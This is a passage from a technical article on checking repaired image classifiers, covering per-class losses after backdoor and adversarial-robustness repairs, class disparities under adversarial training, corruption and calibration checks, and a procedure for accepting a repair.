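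An owner can't predict which classes the repair will damage. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, trigger and repair method, the attacker's target class was never the worst affected. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes.

These repairs remove a reaction to a planted trigger, so the results don't measure robustness to adversarial examples. The same measurement works for repairs against adversarial examples because it compares clean accuracy before and after any change to the network. Those repairs also alter weights that many classes share, and their designers usually report only the overall drawdown. The losses in individual classes may be larger or smaller than in the backdoor study, so the owner should calculate them for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

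Checking many classes raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, that chance is about 40%. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences found. It also works for per-class tests.

### Why robustness differs between classes

Adversarial training also affects classes unequally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and with PGD. The ordinary network had no robust accuracy in any class at 8/255. Adversarial training brought these changes:

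| Class | Change in clean accuracy | Change in accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −23.5 points | +17.3 points |
| Dog | −16.9 points | +33.5 points |
| Ship | −2.9 points | +59.2 points |
| Automobile | −4.3 points | +65.7 points |

The classes that were hardest for the ordinary network lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a very simple classifier and only two classes, one more spread out than the other.

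As an example, take a single feature. Its values centre on −2 with a standard deviation of 1 in the compact class, and on 2 with a standard deviation of 2 in the spread-out class. The attacker can shift the feature by 1. Ordinary training puts the border between the classes at −0.34, and adversarial training moves it to 0.24:

| Border | Clean, compact class | Clean, spread-out class | Robust, compact class | Robust, spread-out class | Robust, average |
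|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| 0.24 | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 77.0% |

Average robust accuracy rises by 2.3 points, but the spread-out class loses 10 points of robust accuracy and almost 7 points of clean accuracy. A repair optimized only for the average can produce the same result.

The pattern persists in published models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 models using a score based on the classifier's confidence instead of attacks. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 models and "dog" in the other four. They also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. However, a model with low scores for every class can't have a large gap. Their relative measure of inequality was lowest for the model with the highest overall score, so the apparent conflict between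 robustness and equality across classes depends partly on how one measures inequality.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) tried to reduce the differences between classes by giving some classes more weight in training, which lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divided CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and reports gains in both groups from a newer training method, so a general gain doesn't have to come at the expense of the hard classes.

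### Corrupted images and confidence

A repaired model may also do worse on images that are blurred, noisy or badly lit. The owner should apply each kind of corruption to the test images and compare the original and repaired models' accuracy on each kind separately, because an average over 15 kinds could rise by two points even if accuracy on foggy images fell by 20.

Confidence can change even when labels don't. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the images it labels with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, the owner groups the test images by confidence and calculates

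calibration error = Σ (share of images in the group) · |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 images, with a confidence of 0.90 on each. After a repair, it is right on 890, with a confidence of 0.99 on each. Accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.10. A person who reviews every image with a confidence below 0.95 would now see none of them, and so would miss all 110 mistakes. Dividing all class scores by a suitable constant can often correct this overconfidence without changing any predicted label. The owner should choose the constant on the selection set.

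Repairs can disturb class probabilities considerably. In *AIREPAIR*, Song and colleagues measured the share of cases in which a network gives a group of related classes a very high or very low combined probability. The tool DeepRepair raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered that share by 9.46 points.

### An acceptance procedure

Before opening the test set, the owner should write down the intended claim, the smallest gain worth having, and the largest acceptable loss overall, per class and per corruption. The evidence to require depends on the claim:

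| Claim | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| The repair corrects the listed inputs | The model, in the form that will go into use, labels every listed input correctly. Losses stay within the limits, and a new attack shows no fall in robust accuracy. |
| The repair guarantees regions | A proof covers every stated region, with its norm, its budget and the pixels that may change. The output depends only on the image received, and losses stay within the limits. |
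| The repair makes the model more robust in general | On unopened test images, the model has been through the full order of attacks, including an adaptive one. The whole interval for the paired gain lies above the smallest useful gain, and losses stay within the limits. |

Testing the first claim requires a new attack because a repair can correct the listed examples yet weaken the model on other inputs, as PRDNN apparently did on MNIST at a budget of 0.05. For the third claim, the low end of a gain of 6.0 ± 2.5 points is 3.5, which is enough if the owner asked for at least three points but not if they asked for five.

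The owner should keep the original weights and return to them if a loss exceeds its limit or a later attack removes the gain that justified the repair. Further fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy risks reducing accuracy under attack. Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned one robust model to preserve an older model's correct answers on clean images. Its error rate on clean images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 59.35% to 15.95%.

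For ordinary mistakes, Song and colleagues recommend trying direct weight changes first, then fine-tuning or retraining, and adding new components last. They expect direct changes to work less well in networks with millions of weights, where the search becomes too large. An owner who needs general robustness, and has the training data and computing time, should start with adversarial fine-tuning or full retraining. Retraining is also the better choice if every new attack on the repaired model reveals many more failures. The retrained model needs the same class-by-class check.
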